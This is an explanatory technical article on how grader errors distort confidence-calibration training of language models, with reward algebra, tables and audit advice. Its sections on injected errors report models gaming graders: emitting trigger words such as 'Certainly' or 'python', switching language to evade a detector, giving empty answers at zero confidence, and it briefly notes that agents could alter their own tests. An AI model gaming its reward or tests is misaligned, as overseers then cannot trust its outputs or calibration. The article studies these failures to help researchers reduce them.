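# Finding and reducing grader error when language models are trained to state their confidence

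## How confidence training works and where the grader enters

Confidence training teaches a language model to state, with each answer, the probability that the answer is right. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a numerical reward, and an update makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Ordinarily, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and models tend to become overconfident. A confidence reward also depends on the stated probability, so a wrong answer given at 0.9 gets a lower reward than the same answer given at 0.2.

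In practice, an automatic grader decides which answers are right. It can be a string rule, a program or another language model. The reward compares the model's stated confidence with the grader's verdict, which is sometimes wrong, so a model can score well by predicting the grader's verdict rather than whether its answer is correct. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) list this among the limitations of their experiments in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, writing that noise in the evaluation "may seep into confidence estimates". Few experiments have tested this effect directly, and most of the evidence on grader error comes from training that rewards accuracy alone.

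### One training step

The standard example is RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) applied it to Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. One of their two training sets was a version of HotpotQA, a collection of questions whose answers require facts from more than one paragraph.

A step begins with a question. The model reasons in writing, gives an answer, notes what might be wrong with it, and ends with a confidence between 0 and 1. Tags around each part let a program pick out the answer and the number. The model does this 32 times for the same question, with some randomness, so both the answers and the confidences vary. The grader compares each answer with the reference answer, the one stored in the dataset, and returns a verdict v: 1 for accepted, 0 for rejected. With q for the stated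 confidence, the reward is

v − (q − v)²

The first term pays for an accepted answer. The second subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance between the confidence and the verdict. (A smaller matter is an extra reward for using the tags properly.) The update then compares each response with the average of its group, raising the probability of responses that earned more than the average and lowering the rest. Here is a group of four instead of 32, with an average reward of 0.125:

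| Verdict | Stated confidence | Reward | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 0.9 | 0.99 | +0.865 |
| Accepted | 0.2 | 0.36 | +0.235 |
| Rejected | 0.2 | −0.04 | −0.165 |
| Rejected | 0.9 | −0.81 | −0.935 |

Writing 0.9 instead of 0.2 raises the model's reward by 0.63 if the grader accepts the answer and lowers it by 0.77 if it does not. The higher number therefore gives a higher expected reward only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 0.55, the midpoint of 0.2 and 0.9. No one gives the model the correct probability. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) points out that this probability is not observable and that supervised training would need an artificial substitute for it. The model learns only from the grader's verdicts, each a zero or a one. Twenty thousand questions with 32 responses each require 640,000 verdicts, far too many for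 people to supply.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. For example, 70% of the answers it gives at 0.7 confidence should be right. Formally, P(a = 1 | q = x) = x for every x between 0 and 1, where q is the stated confidence and a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. On HotpotQA, this error was 0.03 with RLCR, compared with 0.37 under accuracy-only training.

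A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its stated confidence does not help anyone tell correct answers from incorrect ones. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated if it gives every answer a confidence of 0.6.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome a, (q − a)², where a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Lower is better. Suppose an answer's true probability of being correct, p, is 0.7. If the model writes 0.7, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it writes 0.9, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, and writing 0.5 also gives 0.25. In general the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when the model states the true probability. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. Not every similar rule is proper. If the penalty were the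 plain distance between q and the outcome, the expected penalty in the same example would be 0.42 for writing 0.7 and 0.30 for writing 1, so the model would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

### Why the reward needs a correctness term

A model trained on the Brier score alone can avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. When a model honestly reports its probability p of being correct, its expected penalty is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and zero when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong.

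Models trained only on the Brier score have learned to give useless answers with confidence 0. Tan and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model with several reward functions on four datasets. Under the Brier score alone, the model gave responses such as "Unknown" with confidence 0, and accuracy fell to 0.03% or less at every level of difficulty. With a correctness term added, accuracy stayed at 65.0% on HotpotQA, compared with 65.7% for accuracy-only training. Damani and colleagues saw the same collapse even though they started from a model that accuracy training had already brought to 63%. Their model ended up giving empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, which made it perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.00.

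The correctness term removes the incentive to fail deliberately. With honest confidence and a grader that makes no mistakes, the expected RLCR reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so an answer that is more likely to be correct always has a higher expected reward. Doubling the weight of the Brier penalty, however, changes the expected reward to p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. On such questions, a deliberate failure at confidence 0 has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, the doubled penalty reduced accuracy most on hard questions, as this arithmetic predicts. On a version of HotpotQA with some source paragraphs removed, accuracy fell from 21.0% to 9.6% on hard questions and from 62.7% to 53.0% on easy ones.

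Bani-Harouni and colleagues protect accuracy in another way. They have the model answer first, treat that answer as fixed, and train only the words that express the confidence, using a logarithmic score in place of the Brier score. A wrong verdict can therefore distort only the confidence, whereas in RLCR the verdict appears in both terms, so the same mistake also pushes the model towards or away from the answer.

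### Kinds of grader

The simplest grader is a string match. Damani and colleagues used exact match for HotpotQA, which marks "USA" wrong if the reference answer is "United States". Bani-Harouni and colleagues used a looser test, word overlap, for two of their datasets. They computed an F1 score, which combines the share of the answer's words found in the reference with the share of the reference's words found in the answer, and accepted any answer that scored above 0.5. "Paris, Texas" passes against the reference "Paris" with a score of about 0.67.

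For mathematics, a checker can parse the model's answer and the reference answer and test whether they are equal in value, which is better than comparing characters. Damani and colleagues used math-verify, an open program that does this. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, used a checker that finds the last boxed expression in a response and tests whether it is numerically equal to the reference.

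A judge model is a language model that grades answers, with or without a reference answer. For several test sets, Damani and colleagues gave an eight-billion-parameter Llama model the question, the reference and the extracted answer, and asked for "YES" or "NO". They withheld the reasoning because it might bias the judge. They used this judge only for evaluation; the training rewards came from exact match and math-verify. Cai and colleagues gave a small judge the problem and the proposed solution, but no reference answer, and used it to recheck answers that the rule checker had rejected. A judge without a reference can easily handle a difference in notation, but on a hard problem it has to produce the correct answer itself.

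### Where errors enter

A judge or rule can apply its test correctly and still return a wrong verdict because the reference answer is wrong or incomplete. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report annotation errors in 62% of a sample of questions that ask for database queries. They also cite an attempt to collect wrong answers from a model, where 16.4% of the answers collected were actually correct. Some were included because the references were incomplete, and others because equivalence tests failed to match them to the reference.

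Next, the program has to extract the final answer from a long response. If it picks up an intermediate result or finds nothing, it can't make a valid comparison. According to Gupta and Joshi, the extraction method alone can change scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

The checker itself can also introduce errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that tested four configurations of widely used math checkers on mathematically equivalent rewrites of the reference answer. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient 95.2%. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger. Two teams that both report using "a math checker" may therefore be training on quite different verdicts. A model that works in a computer environment may also be able to alter the tests that grade it, a problem that hardly arises with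 short written answers.

### Errors in two directions

A grader's false positive rate, α, is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false negative rate, β, is the share of correct answers it rejects. Cai and colleagues measured both rates for a rule checker and a judge model on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and Gupta and Joshi reproduce the results. The rule checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while the judge model had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. J = 1 − α − β measures how much signal remains in the verdicts, and is about 0.90 for the rule checker and 0.50 for the judge.

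Suppose that 60 of 100 answers are right. At these rates, the rule checker accepts about 54 answers and misgrades 6. The judge rejects about 10 of the right answers and accepts about 13 of the wrong ones, so it accepts about 64 in all. The judge's total is slightly closer to the true 60 than the rule checker's, but the judge misgrades almost four times as many answers. A plausible overall score is therefore poor evidence that the individual grades are correct, and confidence training depends on those grades.

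These rates can vary for both rules and judges. Gupta and Joshi report rule checkers that recognise 86 to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35 to 58% in general science. They also cite a model-based grader that leans the opposite way from the judge above, with 2.0% false positives and 39.2% false negatives.

### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

Graders with the same error rates can misgrade different answers. Grading errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the answer is actually correct. Cai and colleagues deliberately introduced such errors in accuracy-only training by flipping the reward for 10% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones, regardless of content.

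An error is systematic when its chance depends on some feature of the question or the answer. For example, a string rule that rejects "0.5" because the stored answer is "1/2" does so every time, and treats other decimals the same way. Cai and colleagues simulated this too, with a false negative rate of 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others. Real graders tend to err systematically. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question, though they caution that the question's difficulty may explain part of it.

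Exploitable errors are systematic false positives that the model in training can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run that rewarded only accuracy, in which the judge tended to accept responses that opened like reasoning. By the end, 94.26% of the model's outputs were "Thought Process:". A wrong reference answer also produces false positives, but only on its own question, so the model can't learn a trick from it that works on other questions.

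Variation in a judge's verdicts between repeated runs is different from random error in the sense defined above. A judge model that samples its words with some randomness may accept an answer in one run and reject the identical answer in the next. Setting the sampling temperature to 0, as Damani and colleagues did, removes most of this variation but does not correct mistakes. Running the judge several times and taking a majority vote may not help either. If a judge accepts a particular wrong answer in nine runs out of ten, the majority vote will almost certainly accept it too. A perfectly repeatable grader can still make random errors if they fall on answers without regard to any feature.

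Random errors also need not cancel out. Cai and colleagues used error rates of 20% for right answers and 10% for wrong ones. If a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, a grader with those rates accepts on average 64 of the right answers and 2 of the wrong ones. The model's measured accuracy is then about 66% instead of 80%, and grading more answers doesn't close the gap. Systematic errors, for their part, can cancel out in the total if the grader is too lenient with one group of answers and too strict with another.

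## What a wrong grade does to the confidence a model learns

Training with RLCR teaches a model to state the chance that the grader will accept its answer. If the grader makes no errors, that chance equals the probability that the answer is correct. A faulty grader usually makes the two numbers differ, by an amount we can calculate with a little algebra.

### The confidence that earns the highest reward

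The RLCR reward is v − (q − v)², where v is the verdict and q the stated confidence. Expanding the square gives v − q² + 2qv − v². Because v is either 0 or 1, v² equals v, and the reward simplifies to

2qv − q²

Let s be the acceptance probability, the chance that the grader accepts the answer. The average value of v is then s, so the expected reward is

2qs − q² = s² − (q − s)²

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when q = s, where it equals s². The answer that the grader is most likely to accept therefore has the highest expected reward. Whether an answer is correct affects the expected reward only through its effect on s.

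Damani and colleagues prove the corresponding result for correctness. Their theorem assumes only that the outcome is 1 with some probability and 0 otherwise, so it also applies when the outcome is acceptance by a faulty grader. The logarithmic score that Bani-Harouni and colleagues use also has its maximum at q = s.

A string rule always gives the same verdict on the same answer, but the model can still be uncertain what that verdict will be. The chance of acceptance, s, is therefore the share of accepted answers among those that the model cannot tell apart. This follows a point about correctness from Damani and colleagues, who note that a written answer is already right or wrong, but a predictor with limited information can still be unsure which. The model can adjust its confidence to a grader's behaviour only where it can recognise the features that trigger it.

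### Random errors

A grader accepts a correct answer with probability 1 − β and a wrong one with probability α. If its errors are random, an answer with true probability p of being correct has the acceptance probability

s = (1 − β)p + α(1 − p) = α + Jp

where J = 1 − α − β. The table gives the confidence with the highest expected reward for four graders. The last two use the error rates that Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500, treated here as if the errors were random.

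| Grader | α | β | Confidence when p = 0.9 | When p = 0.5 | When p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Strict string match | 0 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Rule checker for mathematics | 0 | 0.104 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Judge model without a reference | 0.336 | 0.162 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.39 |

Random grading errors pull every confidence towards α/(α + β), the one value at which s equals p. With equal error rates this value is 0.5, so the model becomes underconfident about answers with a higher chance than that of being correct and overconfident about those with a lower chance. A grader whose only errors are false negatives pulls every confidence towards 0. For the judge model the value is about 0.67, so a model trained on its verdicts would be overconfident about every answer with a lower chance of being correct.

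With the strict string match, if an answer is right nine times in ten, the model's expected reward is 0.13 for stating a confidence of 0.9 and 0.17 for stating 0.2. Scored against the truth, the learned confidence of 0.52 has an expected Brier score of 0.233, which is worse than the 0.09 for the correct confidence of 0.9 and only slightly better than the 0.25 for writing 0.5 beside every answer.

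Testing the model with the same grader does not reveal the problem. Confidence equal to s matches the share of answers the grader accepts, so the measured calibration error is zero. More training data does not help either, because the model already maximizes the reward.

Random errors preserve the order of answers as long as J is above zero, because a higher p then gives a higher s. The model therefore still picks the answer most likely to be correct, and its stated confidence still separates strong answers from weak ones. The distortion is linear, so anyone who knows α and β can undo it.

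Grader error does less harm in accuracy-only training. As Gupta and Joshi explain, a response earns α + J on average if it is correct and α if it is wrong. Subtracting the group average removes α, and J only scales the update, much as a smaller learning rate would. In RLCR, the expected reward is 2qα + 2qJp − q², where q is the stated confidence. Because q varies within the group, subtracting the average does not remove the α term. A response that states a high confidence therefore gains more from false positives than one that states a low confidence.

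Wrong grades could distort confidence severely even when they lower accuracy by only a few points. In an experiment in the survey, Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on MATH-500 after accuracy-only training in which 40% of the questions had flipped rewards, compared with 75.85% without noise. Flipping 40% of verdicts gives α = β = 0.4 and J = 0.2. If the same errors entered a confidence reward, the model would maximize its expected reward by stating a confidence of 0.60 for an answer certain to be right and 0.40 for one certain to be wrong. Accuracy does not always hold up this well. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards, and in another study flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered accuracy by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

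### Systematic errors

When the grader's error rates depend on a feature of the answer, they can also change which answer the model prefers. Suppose a model can give either of two answers to a question. Answer A is right 30% of the time, but the grader accepts it 80% of the time, perhaps because it tends to accept answers in that form. Answer B is right 60% of the time and accepted 60% of the time.

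| | Chance of being right | Chance of acceptance | Best expected reward with this grader | With an error-free grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Answer B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The model learns to give answer A with a confidence of 0.80. A would still earn more than B if the model stated A's true probability of being correct, 0.30, because the expected reward would be 0.39, above the best for B. No single rescaling of the confidence can fix this, because the model now gives the worse answer.

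Systematic false negatives can be less harmful, because the model can learn to avoid them. Cai and colleagues simulated two answer formats, with false negative rates of 5% and 45%. For an answer that is right 90% of the time, the confidence that maximizes expected reward is about 0.86 in the first format and 0.50 in the second. The expected rewards are 0.73 and 0.25, so the model has a strong incentive to switch to the first format. After it switches, most of the false negatives disappear, and its confidence moves close to the true probability of being right.

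The model cannot avoid the grader's error in that way when the feature belongs to the question. If the reference answers for one subject are poor, the model gets the most reward by stating low confidence throughout that subject, however good its answers are. If it cannot recognise the affected questions, it can only learn the average acceptance rate across affected and unaffected questions.

All of this concerns the optimum of the reward, which a real training run may not reach. None of the studies cited here added known grader errors to a numerical confidence reward and then checked the learned confidence against the truth. The closest evidence comes from related problems.

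### Choosing a confidence rule with exact match

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, studied how developers choose between rules for computing confidence. The study did not use reinforcement learning. Two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a compressed Qwen3-8B, answered questions from three datasets and stated a probability for each answer. A developer can use that probability unchanged, adjust it with a curve fitted to graded answers, or assign the same confidence to every answer. Developers usually keep the rule with the lowest Brier score.

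In a pilot, Feng and colleagues used exact match to fit the curves and to choose a rule for each combination of dataset and model. They fixed these choices before human annotators labelled the test answers. The annotators judged 115 answers correct and 26 incorrect. Exact match had accepted none of the incorrect answers but had rejected 48 of the correct ones, a false negative rate of 42%. The earlier table uses this rate for the strict string match.

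The chosen rules scored 0.239 Brier points better than the raw confidence on the exact-match labels, but 0.103 points worse (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166) on the human labels for the same answers and predictions. The chosen rules were too cautious. In a system that shows only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, they would withhold 57.4 more correct answers per 100 than the raw confidence would, and only 7.8 more wrong ones. At a threshold of 0.5, they would withhold 28.4 more correct answers per 100 and 2.8 more wrong ones.

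The result fits the formula for s. Humans accepted 82% of the 141 answers, while exact match accepted 48%. A rule calibrated to exact match on answers like these has to state a confidence of about 0.48 on average, so few of its confidences can reach a threshold of 0.8.

Feng and colleagues also derive an identity that gives the effect of each grading error. Take two rules that assign confidences q₁ and q₂ to the same answer. Under the grader's verdict, the difference between their Brier scores is

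(q₁ − v)² − (q₂ − v)² = q₁² − q₂² − 2v(q₁ − q₂)

Replacing v with the truth a gives the difference that an error-free grader would find. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

−2(q₁ − q₂)(v − a)

The average of this over all answers is how much the grader shifts the comparison. An answer contributes nothing if its grade is right or if the two rules give it the same confidence. In one case from the pilot, a fitted curve assigned a confidence of 0.72 to a correct answer whose raw confidence was 1.00. Exact match marked the answer wrong, so q₁ − q₂ is −0.28 and v − a is −1. For this answer, the error shifts the comparison by 0.56 in favour of the fitted curve.

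The same algebra applies inside an RLCR update. If two responses give the same answer with different confidences q₁ and q₂, a grading error shifts the difference between their rewards by 2(q₁ − q₂)(v − a). This shift always favours the lower confidence after a false negative and the higher one after a false positive, so errors in one direction add up over training.

The size of the reversal is uncertain. Feng and colleagues repeated the procedure on 255 new questions, but chose one rule for all models and datasets. Under exact match, the rule chosen by exact match scored 0.121 points better than the raw confidence. On 144 test answers with human labels, it scored 0.017 points worse. The direction was the same as before, but the interval for this loss, −0.031 to 0.060, includes zero. Counting 32 abstentions as failures raised the loss to 0.051, with an interval that excludes zero. The candidate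 rules scored similarly on the new questions, so choosing the wrong one could do less harm.

Loosening the string match only partly helps. In the pilot, accepting any answer that contains a reference reduced the missed correct answers from 48 to 19, but it also accepted 2 of the 26 wrong ones. Judge models did better. On the pooled pilot answers, every judge tested led to the same choice as the human labels, though within single combinations of dataset and model they sometimes did not. Feng and colleagues compared six pairs of rules in eight groups of answers. When a judge scored answers on a five-point scale, its systematic error worked against the human preference in 29 of the 48 comparisons. When a judge only picked an error category, which a fixed table then converted to a score, its systematic error worked against the human preference in 4.

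In one group, the five-point judge had led to the wrong rule. Feng and colleagues shuffled its errors among answers with the same dataset, model and human label, which kept the error rates unchanged. Only 8.2% of the shuffles still led to the wrong rule, so in this group the damage came mainly from which answers the judge misgraded rather than how many.

### When the grader and the confidence share a bias

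Stated confidence can also look informative because it and the grader depend on the same irrelevant feature. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in evaluation, without training any model on the grades. It compared eight uncertainty measures on four models and four datasets, changing only the method for deciding which answers were correct.

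Their main metric was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has lower uncertainty than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. If grading errors are unrelated to the uncertainty measure, they pull AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any measure. For example, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers and error rates of 10% in both directions, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. If the errors are related to the measure, its AUROC can rise or fall, and the ranking of measures can change.

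Answer length has caused grader errors to correlate with measured uncertainty. One common uncertainty measure uses the probability that the model assigns to its whole answer. This is the product of the probabilities of each token (a word or part of a word), so it falls as the answer gets longer, and long answers look uncertain. Some word-overlap graders also mark long answers down, because every extra word lowers the share of the answer that matches the reference. A long, correct answer can therefore look uncertain and also be graded as wrong. In Santilli and colleagues' comparison, using answer length alone as the uncertainty measure was competitive under graders based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last under judge models.

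Santilli and colleagues also collected human labels for 450 answers, with four annotators for each. Judge models agreed most with the annotators and were least affected by length. The word-overlap graders' results depended heavily on the score at which an answer counted as correct, and the best cut-off differed between datasets. Judge models may still share less visible biases with stated confidence. Santilli and colleagues suggest vocabulary and writing style, but did not test either.

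A shared bias makes rankings misleading in evaluation, and the reward in confidence training would create such a bias. If a grader rejects long answers too often, length helps to predict its verdict, so a model gets more reward by stating lower confidence for long answers. The model would then appear well calibrated under that grader.

### Training on wrong labels

Supervised training, in which a model learns from labelled examples instead of rewards, gives a more direct test of the prediction. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a small model called Laya to choose among named options, such as the departments that could handle a support ticket. Laya gives a probability for every option and writes no text. They replaced some of the 2,818 training labels with wrong ones and tested the model on 1,065 examples whose labels they left unchanged.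 Each mean confidence below is the reported accuracy plus the reported gap.

| Wrong labels in training | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Confidence minus accuracy | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 86.9 | 93.5 | +6.6 | 7.0 |
| 10%, chosen at random | 86.7 | 82.1 | −4.6 | 6.4 |
| 20%, chosen at random | 83.5 | 71.2 | −12.3 | 13.1 |
| 40%, chosen at random | 78.1 | 53.8 | −24.3 | 24.4 |
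| 20%, swapped with a similar option | 79.4 | 72.2 | −7.2 | 8.9 |

With 10% random grading errors, accuracy barely moved, but mean confidence dropped by about 11 points. The calibration error hardly changed because it measures only the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, and the model had gone from somewhat overconfident to somewhat underconfident.

A model that predicts its training labels would produce roughly these numbers. If 20% of labels were randomly wrong, as in training, a model that is right 83.5% of the time would match about 67 to 70% of them. The mean confidence was 71%.

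In the last row, whenever Khan and Misri replaced a label, they used the wrong option that the clean models ranked as most plausible. Accuracy fell by 7.4 points, more than twice as much as with random errors at the same rate, but the underconfidence was smaller. One possible reason is that consistent errors are easier to learn as if they were correct. Random errors have no consistent pattern to learn, so they mainly lower the model's confidence.

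The evidence is thin, however, because each noise level had only one training run. Language models wrote all the examples and labels, so even the clean set has some errors. The training procedure also adjusts the confidence scale using a held-back part of the training data, which contained wrong labels too. Khan and Misri therefore cannot separate the effect of this adjustment from that of training on wrong labels.

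### Learning to abstain

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Of the studies that compare two graders during reinforcement learning, it is the closest to confidence training, although its reward doesn't include a numerical confidence.

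Researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved web pages. Their truthfulness score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Training grader | Truthfulness | Wrong answers (%) | Correct answers (%) | Abstentions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | 37.2 | 19.4 | 56.6 | 24.0 |
| Rule | −3.6 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 96.4 |

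Wei and colleagues report only the first two figures for the rule. The other two follow from their definitions. The model answered 3.6% of questions wrongly and had a truthfulness of −3.6, so it answered none correctly, and the rule had taught it to abstain on the other 96.4%.

The reward makes this outcome likely with any grader that is strict enough. If the grader accepts an answer with probability s, the expected reward for answering is s − (1 − s), or 2s − 1. Abstaining earns zero, so answering has the higher expected reward only when s is above 50%. If the grader has a false negative rate of 42% and no false positives, the answer must be more than about 86% likely to be right to meet that condition. Once the false negative rate passes 50%, even an answer that is certain to be correct has a lower expected reward than "I don't know".

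This explanation is plausible but not established, because Wei and colleagues describe the grader only as a "simple rule-based verifier" and do not give its error rates. An example in their paper shows how such a rule could fail. The question is how many times the singer Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year. The model answered 0, and the stored reference is a full sentence stating that she has never won it but has received two nominations. Their judge model accepted the answer, but exact match would have rejected it.

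Judge models also did the final scoring, which could favour a model trained with a judge. But truthfulness stayed between 35.6 and 39.7 across three different judges, and scoring bias could hardly explain a gap as large as the one in the table.

With the same strict grader, a model trained with RLCR would keep answering but state confidences that are too low. The best expected reward under RLCR is s², which is never negative, so the model has no incentive to stop answering. If the Brier penalty is doubled, the model gains that incentive when s drops below one half, as it does with the abstention reward.

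### Injected errors in accuracy-only training

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied how systematic grader errors affect a model's answers when training rewards only accuracy. They used sums of three to six decimal numbers, which a program can compute exactly, so they could insert errors into the verdicts and still track the model's true accuracy. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base for up to 500 steps, with four responses to each of 64 questions per step. With an error-free grader, both models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%.

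| Grader's error | Result |
|---|---|
| Flips verdicts at random | Slower learning, similar final accuracy at moderate rates |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | Slower learning; the model drops the marker |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Much slower learning; the model gets around the language test |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Plateau below the normal accuracy |
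| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Plateau below the normal accuracy |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapse to almost no correct answers |

The models overcame false negatives surprisingly easily. When the grader rejected every correct answer in English, its false negative rate began close to 100%. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. The false negative rate dropped quickly, and both models then learned to do the sums. This works only if the model has some way to avoid the error. If a grader rejects every answer in one subject, the model can't learn that subject from its grades, because no change to an answer would get it accepted.

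False positives did more lasting damage. When the grader accepted near misses, the false positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every response then earned the full reward, so learning stalled because rewards barely differed between responses.

Gupta and Joshi report that final accuracy was 85.6% without errors, 64.3% with the trigger word "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". The model put "Certainly" at the start of an otherwise normal calculation. With "python", its whole way of answering changed, and it wrote program code followed by an invented output with an arbitrary number.

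Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity called conditional advantage. For all responses that contain a trigger, they average how much better or worse each one is than the others in its group, judged by the true answer. A positive value means that responses with the trigger tend to be correct more often. They then repeated the experiment with a range of three-token phrases as triggers:

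- Phrases that were common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage led to collapse.
- Common phrases with a positive value usually led to a plateau.
- Rare phrases with a negative value faded away during training and did little harm.
- Rare phrases with a positive value could spread along with correct answers and also end in a plateau.

The initial error rate was a poor predictor of how training turned out. In one comparison, a grader accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer. Egashira and colleagues then cut the accepted range in half, so that it lay only above or only below the right answer. The new grader accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, so it would have looked more accurate in an audit before training, but training with it ended worse, especially for OLMo. This is probably because a one-sided range rewards consistent overestimates or underestimates.

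These results come from a single simple task with artificial errors, but they suggest that the errors most harmful to accuracy may not be ranked the same way for confidence training. Random errors reduce accuracy only slightly but would permanently bias the confidence. Systematic false negatives that the model can avoid might disturb confidence only until it learns to avoid them. With an exploitable false positive, the grader accepts every response that contains the trigger, so s is 1 and the best confidence is also 1. A model that ended up like the one in the "python" run would then state complete certainty while being wrong more than 99% of the time, and it would appear perfectly calibrated when measured against the grader's verdicts.

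### Natural errors in code tests

False positives do not always lead to plateau or collapse. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied MBPP, a set of short programming tasks with about three tests each. Some wrong programs pass all the tests for a task. These errors are systematic, because the same wrong program passes every time, but they arise naturally rather than from a designed trigger.

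Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 tasks. One was rewarded for passing the original tests, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Everything else was the same, and each version had five runs of 400 steps. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On new tasks, the two versions differed by only 0.20 points, and the upper bound on the loss was 0.75 points. Two other small models also showed no loss above the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance.

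The harm apparently stayed small because the model never learned to exploit the weak tests. The share of false positives was at its long-run level from the first steps, and the untrained model produced the same wrong outputs. In the largest category of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different and showed no sign of a common trick. A wrong program that passes three weak tests on one task is of little use on the next, unlike a word such as "Certainly", which works on every task. All three models were small and the training was short, so a stronger model, or one trained for longer, might still learn to exploit the tests.

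Some of the apparent false positives were also not real errors. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs from the Qwen runs that had earned a reward but failed the additional tests, and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. Many of the others had failed because of problems in the additional tests.

Even this fairly harmless grader would probably distort a confidence reward. The model would learn to match its confidence to the inflated pass rate, so on the training tasks it would be overconfident by roughly 8 points as measured by the additional tests, or about 4 if only the confirmed errors count. Most of this overconfidence would be on the tasks with the weakest tests, to the extent that the model could recognise those tasks.

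## Auditing the grader with human labels

People cannot check every verdict in a training run, but they can audit the grader by labelling a sample of graded answers as correct or wrong. Comparing their labels with the verdicts gives estimates of the false positive rate α and the false negative rate β. These estimates can be badly off if the sample differs from the answers the model trains on, or if the labellers make mistakes.

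### Setting up the audit

An audit starts with a written definition of "correct". Feng and colleagues told their annotators to accept an answer if it answered what was asked without a material factual error. The annotators had separate labels for abstentions and for questions that nobody could settle, such as those that depended on an unstated date. The answers came from EVOUNA, a public collection of question-answering output whose own labels record whether each answer agrees with stored references. One of its reference lists gives Cleveland as the largest city in Ohio, so "Columbus" is correct under Feng and colleagues' definition but not under EVOUNA's.

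The audited answers should come from the model in training, because a grader's errors depend on how that model writes. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trains a model to produce counterexamples and checks them with a separate program for each theorem. The researchers replaced a hand-written test suite for these programs with an audit of 177 counterexamples that their trained models had produced. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends justifying any use of one audit for several models, because J can differ between them. The same caution applies to a single model before and after training.

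The next step is to sample accepted and rejected answers separately. Cai and colleagues rechecked only the answers their small judge rejected, which is enough to estimate β if false positives are rare, but not to estimate α. They sampled both groups for a correction that needed both rates.

Labellers should not see the grader's verdict or the model's stated confidence, because either could sway them. The protocol in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) hides the automatic judgments, the model's identity and its training condition, and finalizes the grader's prompts and the sampling plan before anyone looks at a human label. By contrast, Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, asked one annotator to agree or disagree with a judge model's verdicts on 99 claims. Agreement was 87.9 to 93.9% for the two most common verdicts, but it is impossible to tell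 how much of it came from showing the annotator those verdicts.

Finally, two people should label each answer independently, and a third should settle their disagreements. Feng and colleagues' adjudicator saw both labels and the reasons for them, but not the grader's scores.

### From audited verdicts to error rates

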